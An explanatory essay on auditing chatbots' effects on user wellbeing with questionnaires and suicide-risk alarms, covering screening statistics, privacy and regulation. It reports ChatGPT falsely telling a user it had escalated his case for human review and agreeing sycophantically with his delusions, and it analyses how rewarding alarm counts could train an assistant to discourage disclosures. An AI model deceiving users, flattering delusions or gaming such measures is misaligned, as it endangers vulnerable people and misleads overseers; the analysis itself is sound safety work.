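|---|---|
| Release the top scorer | 1.87 |
| Release any of the top ten, ignoring their scores | 0.77 |
| Reject the bottom two and release any other, ignoring their scores | 0.18 |

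Rejecting the worst versions of an assistant selects for high scores about a tenth as strongly as choosing the best one, and it can still stop a version that does serious harm. Once a version has passed, the developer gains nothing from a higher score.

The pressure to raise the scores returns when a version fails. The engineers might find out what was hurting people and fix it, or they might keep adjusting the model until it passed. An auditor can make the latter harder by asking for an explanation of the failure and retesting with interviews instead of the same questionnaire. A company with an expensive launch at stake will still want its model to pass, and over the years its models may drift towards whatever does. That is a reason to check the scores against interviews regularly and replace a questionnaire when the two stop agreeing. The audit is still worth having, because without it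 the developer would release versions based on thumbs ratings and usage alone.

### Who should hold the answers?

A developer that stores its users' PHQ-9 answers next to their conversations already has the data it needs to train a reward model. It may sincerely promise not to, but it could abandon that promise under a new owner or after poor financial results. If an outside body holds the answers, keeping the promise no longer depends on the developer's restraint.

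A partial precedent dates from spring 2026, when Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The groups could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic, which could review them only for accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude. The researchers never saw the conversations. Claude sorted them into categories and the researchers received the percentages, so they had little chance of noticing when conversations were sorted badly. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. Anthropic found the arrangement slow and expensive to run.

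A wellbeing audit could keep people's answers separate from their conversations. The auditor needs only the answers, contact details and the version of the assistant each person used. The developer already has the conversations and doesn't need the answers. The auditor then couldn't trace a bad result to particular replies, which is a real loss, but nobody could quietly turn the audit into training data.

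Even averages can reveal one person's score. If the auditor reports an average PHQ-9 total of 8.00 for 100 people, and 7.91 for the remaining 99 after one withdraws, anyone who knows who left can work out that this person scored 17. The auditor should therefore avoid publishing figures for small groups or for groups with nearly the same members.

Participants need to know that they are in an experiment and that versions of the assistant differ, but not which version they have, since that could affect their answers. People who refuse should keep their access to the assistant, and agreeing to an audit should not count as agreeing to training. Regulators may eventually want the results too. Built In reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into how AI companies measure and monitor harm to minors. Consent is more difficult when participants are minors. The last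 PHQ-9 question asks about thoughts of death and self-harm, so people should know before they answer it whether anyone will read their reply in time to help.

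## Can the scores warn that a user is getting worse?

An alarm can go off within minutes of one person submitting the form, whereas an audit takes months and produces averages, which don't help someone who is in trouble this week. Software compares the person's answers with a threshold and, if they cross it, alerts someone trained to respond, who reads the answers, contacts the user and decides what to do next. The alarm fails if any of these steps is missing, for example if the alert arrives on a Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday.

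A user whose depression is slowly deepening and a user who may be about to attempt suicide need different alarms.

### A score that drifts off course

Therapists who track symptoms at every session already have a way to detect gradual worsening. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* describes software that predicts how a patient's scores would normally change and notifies the clinician when the actual scores depart from that prediction.

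Suppose that people who start with a PHQ-9 total of 14, as Ruth did, average 12 two weeks later, and that only one in twenty scores above 17. Her score of 19 would set off the alarm. The alarm would not go off for a man whose score fell from 24 to 19, because he is getting better, but a fixed threshold of 15 would still flag him.

The clinician then needs to know what to do. Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Why do patients go off track?*, studied 413 outpatients who filled in a short symptom questionnaire before each session. When a patient is "not on track", support tools point the therapist to possible obstacles and suggest ways to deal with them. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* credits such notifications with reducing the number of patients who get worse or fail to improve, though not with cutting costs. Ruth has no therapist, so her assistant's developer would have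 to provide someone to receive the alarm.

Frequent surveys also produce frequent false alarms. If each survey has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a stable user, a stable user who answers every fortnight for a year has a 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%, chance of at least one false alarm. The developer can sharply reduce the risk of false alarms by repeating the questions a few days later before contacting anyone. That delay is tolerable when someone is slowly getting worse, but not when they may be suicidal.

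### The ninth question

The PHQ-9 total can improve while a user becomes suicidal. Ruth's total could fall from 14 to 9 because she is sleeping and eating better, while her answer to the ninth question, about thoughts of death or self-harm, rises from 0 to 3. A suicide alarm therefore has to use that answer separately from the total.

*Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death* (Simon and colleagues, 2016) compared patients' answers to this question with later suicide attempts and suicide deaths. It used 1.2 million questionnaires from 509,945 adult outpatients in four American health systems. The table shows the estimated risk over the following two years.

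| Answer to the ninth question | Suicide attempt | Death by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Nearly every day | 3.5% | 0.19% |

An earlier study by the same team, in one health system, similarly found that patients with frequent thoughts of death or self-harm were about six times as likely to attempt suicide within a year as those with none.

The answer is much less useful for predicting what one person will do this week. Even among people who answered "nearly every day", about 1 in 500 attempted suicide within seven days. Their extra risk shrank over time but was still clear after 18 months, so a single phone call on the day of the alarm would not cover the period of risk. Simon and colleagues recommend treating such thoughts as a lasting vulnerability.

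An alarm based on this question would miss many of the people at risk. People who had answered "not at all" accounted for 39% of the suicide attempts and 36% of the suicide deaths within 30 days of a questionnaire. Some may have concealed their thoughts, and others may not have had any until later. The question seems to miss a larger share of teenagers at risk. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* tested a version for adolescents and found that 67.9% of those who attempted suicide within a year had reported no such thoughts on this question.

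A lower threshold catches more people but makes each alarm less informative. An alarm for any answer above "not at all" would have caught 61% of the attempts in the following month, in a group whose two-year risk was below 2%. An alarm only for "more than half the days" or worse would have caught about 35%, in a group whose risk was about 3%.

These figures come from patients whose clinicians usually saw the answers and could act on them, so the risk might have been higher if no clinician had acted. More than half of the questionnaires came from people with a recent mental health diagnosis or treatment, so the same answer could mean something different from a user who opened an assistant to plan a holiday.

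### Asking a second set of questions

The ninth question doesn't distinguish a passing wish to be dead from a plan, but the screening version of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale does, with up to six questions. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Primary Care Screen with Triage Points* begins by asking whether the person has wished to be dead or not to wake up, and whether they have actually thought about killing themselves. If they have, the next questions ask whether they have considered how, had some intention of acting, and worked out a plan. The last question asks about anything they have done or prepared to do to end their life.

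Under the scale's general guidelines, answering yes to only the first two questions indicates low risk, thinking about a method indicates moderate risk, and intent, a plan or recent suicidal behaviour indicates high risk. Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* leaves each organisation to decide how to respond to each answer.

The US health service for veterans uses both questionnaires in sequence. According to *Utilizing digital predictive biomarkers to identify Veteran suicide risk*, veterans who screen positive on the PHQ-9 then answer the Columbia questions, and those who screen positive again get a full clinical evaluation.

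More detailed questions still don't make suicide predictable. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, followed 18,684 patients who came to Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department. The best cut-off, having thought about a suicide method, identified 56.5% of those who died by suicide within a week and correctly classed 75.6% of the others as low risk. Of the 3,776 patients who scored at or above it, seven died by suicide within a week, or about 1 in 540. Clinicians didn't rely on the screen alone, and immediately admitted 28% of the patients it classed as low risk.

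### A million users

False alarms outnumber true ones mainly because few people are at risk. Suppose an assistant has a million users, 0.5% of whom are at risk of a suicide attempt over some period, and a screen catches 80% of them and clears 90% of everyone else. The screen would flag 4,000 people who are at risk and 99,500 who aren't. If the developer then gave everyone flagged a second screen that was equally accurate, with errors unrelated to those of the first, it would flag 3,200 people who are at risk and 9,950 who aren't.

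| Stage | Users at risk | Users not at risk | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 995,000 | – |
| Flagged once | 4,000 | 99,500 | 3.9% |
| Flagged twice | 3,200 | 9,950 | 24% |

The first result follows from a general rule:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (share of at-risk users flagged / share of other users flagged)

Before screening, the odds that a user is at risk are 1 to 199. The screen flags 80% of at-risk users and 10% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds by 8. That makes them 8 to 199, or a 3.9% probability that a flagged user is at risk.

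If staff spent ten minutes on each of the 103,500 alarms from the first screen, the work would take about 430 people a 40-hour week. The second screen reduces that to 55 people, but it misses 800 at-risk users in addition to the 1,000 whom the first screen missed.

The second screen will usually help less than this, because the same person is answering similar questions. Someone who says yes to the ninth question because chronic pain makes them weary of life may say yes to the first Columbia question for the same reason. If the second screen clears only 70% of the false alarms instead of 90%, about 10% of the remaining alarms are true.

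Real prediction tools are roughly as accurate as the invented one. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies of algorithms that mostly used health records. Depending on the outcome and type of study, the algorithms caught 45% to 82% of cases and cleared 91% to 95% of other people. The researchers calculated that if an alarm multiplied the odds by 10, only 0.1% of alarms about suicide in the general population would be true, compared with 66% of alarms about repeated self-harm among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves. They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or deciding who gets treatment.

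Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that a low share of true alarms can be acceptable if the response is cheap and harmless. Fazel helped develop one of these tools, but the argument doesn't depend on that tool. They cite an American study of how accurate prediction must be to be worth its cost. If the response was a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, only 0.8% of alarms about suicide attempts had to be true. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy was 1.7%, and the invented screen would meet both.

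The disagreement is partly about what an alarm sets in motion. If B is the benefit of responding to someone at risk and C is the harm of responding to someone who isn't, a response is worthwhile when the probability of risk is above

C / (B + C)

If a friendly message helps someone who needs it 100 times as much as it harms someone who doesn't, the threshold for sending it is about 1%, and one positive screen is enough. If an unannounced police visit helps three times as much as it harms, the threshold is 25%, and two positive screens fall just short. A developer could reasonably send the message to everyone the first screen flags and have a person review the case before doing anything more intrusive. The developer should never treat the lack of an alarm as a reason to refuse help.

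Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. They also accepted that staff who see mostly false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

### What companies do now

AI companies mostly look for signs of danger in users' messages rather than in questionnaire answers. Messages can reveal a crisis sooner, since a PHQ-9 completed on Monday can't detect one that begins on Tuesday.

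OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. According to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI's chief executive put the number of weekly users at 800 million around that time. Together, these figures would mean about 1.2 million people a week have such conversations. Giving each of them five minutes of human attention would take 2,500 full-time staff, not counting the time spent on false alarms.

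OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the events are rare. It accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that some content also got past the company's blocks because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

In most of these conversations, ChatGPT itself responds by suggesting a crisis line or other help. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature, added in May 2026, that can also alert someone the user knows. An adult user nominates a friend or relative, who has to accept. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers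 then examines the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no transcript. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts.

Danger signs may be spread over several conversations, as when someone describes despair on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs and that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests on difficult suicide and self-harm cases, the notes improved safe responses by 39%. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors that could affect how ChatGPT later treats a person.

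Researchers can supervise users much more closely in a small trial than in a widely used product. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, research staff monitored the conversations of about a hundred participants and could step in. Good safety results under those conditions don't show that the same chatbot would be safe with a million users and a few reviewers.

### A month with no alarm

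Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT convinced a user named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report it. ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it had escalated the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

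Adler analyzed the conversation with some of the classifiers that OpenAI and MIT Media Lab had built for research on emotional wellbeing and released publicly that March. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. More than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to Futurism. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in its product, and these flags come from Adler's later analysis, so they don't show that staff saw warnings at the time and ignored them.

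The classifiers examined what ChatGPT wrote, so they didn't rely on Brooks to report a problem. That is an advantage over a questionnaire, because a man who believes he is saving the world may report high wellbeing. Brooks told reporters that he was left shaken and feared he had an undiagnosed mental disorder (Fortune, 2025), but this was after the delusion had collapsed. Still, Adler chose a conversation that he knew had gone badly. To use the classifiers as an alarm, OpenAI would also need to know how often they flag harmless conversations with an agreeable chatbot.

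### What the law requires

California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025, forbids companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicidal conversations, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many such referrals they made, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to make similar referrals and to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. Neither law, as enacted, requires a company to survey its users or have a person contact them.

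The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder, and generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. It had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the technology in November 2025. An app that used PHQ-9 answers to tell people they were depressed would be hard to present as a wellness product. Slingshot AI says that its app Ash neither diagnoses nor treats anyone and isn't built for crises. In its own slides, which are on the FDA's website, the company argues that the existing wellness guidance should apply to such apps.

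### People who hide it or stop answering

Users may conceal suicidal thoughts if they expect an honest answer to lead to a call to their parents or the police. Suppose the developer in the earlier example replaces a friendly message with a call to a relative, and a quarter of the at-risk users who would have been flagged now answer "not at all". The screen then identifies 3,000 of them instead of 4,000, so the call would have to help each person a third more than the message did to achieve the same total benefit.

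Giving users control should reduce this loss. Trusted Contact lets users choose the person in advance, tells them before it alerts that person, and keeps the conversation private. But it can't help someone who has nobody to nominate, or who gets worse and removes the contact.

An unnecessary response can also harm people. An alert might reveal a gay teenager's distress to hostile parents, or give a controlling husband a reason to call his wife unstable. Even a helpline number can hurt if it replaces an answer. A grieving user who mentions wanting to be with his dead wife may want to talk about her, and if he gets the same crisis message every time, he may stop mentioning her.

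Some users in danger will stop responding. In Stockholm, 20.7% of patients had missing ratings on the Columbia screen, and they were more likely than the others to be men and to have a psychotic or substance use disorder. A developer could check on people who stop responding if their last score was high, using an email address or phone number they provided for that purpose. If the developer contacted everyone who stopped responding, most of the messages would go to people who had lost interest in the app.

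### Keeping alarm counts out of the reward

A developer who rewards an assistant for setting off fewer alarms, hoping that this will mean fewer users in danger, could instead train it to discourage people from saying that they are in danger.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share who disclose it | 80% | 40% |
| True alarms | 800 | 480 |

The new version has left 200 more people at risk, yet its count has fallen by 40%. It could lower the count by changing the subject whenever someone sounds hopeless, or by saying that everyone feels that way sometimes. Rewarding a lower count would make such replies more common, even if nobody intended it. Rewarding a higher count would be no better, because the assistant could raise it by suggesting to worried people that they might be suicidal.

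Managers can create the same pressure by releasing whichever version sets off the fewest alarms. California's reporting rule could add to that pressure if journalists or investors treat a high number of referrals as a sign of a dangerous product, when the number may be high because the company looks carefully for problems.

A developer can still train an assistant to respond well after someone discloses suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI does with guidance from clinicians. The training should compare different replies to the same disclosure, so that the assistant is not rewarded for preventing disclosures. Outside interviewers could check whether the alarm works by speaking to a random sample of users, including people who never set it off.
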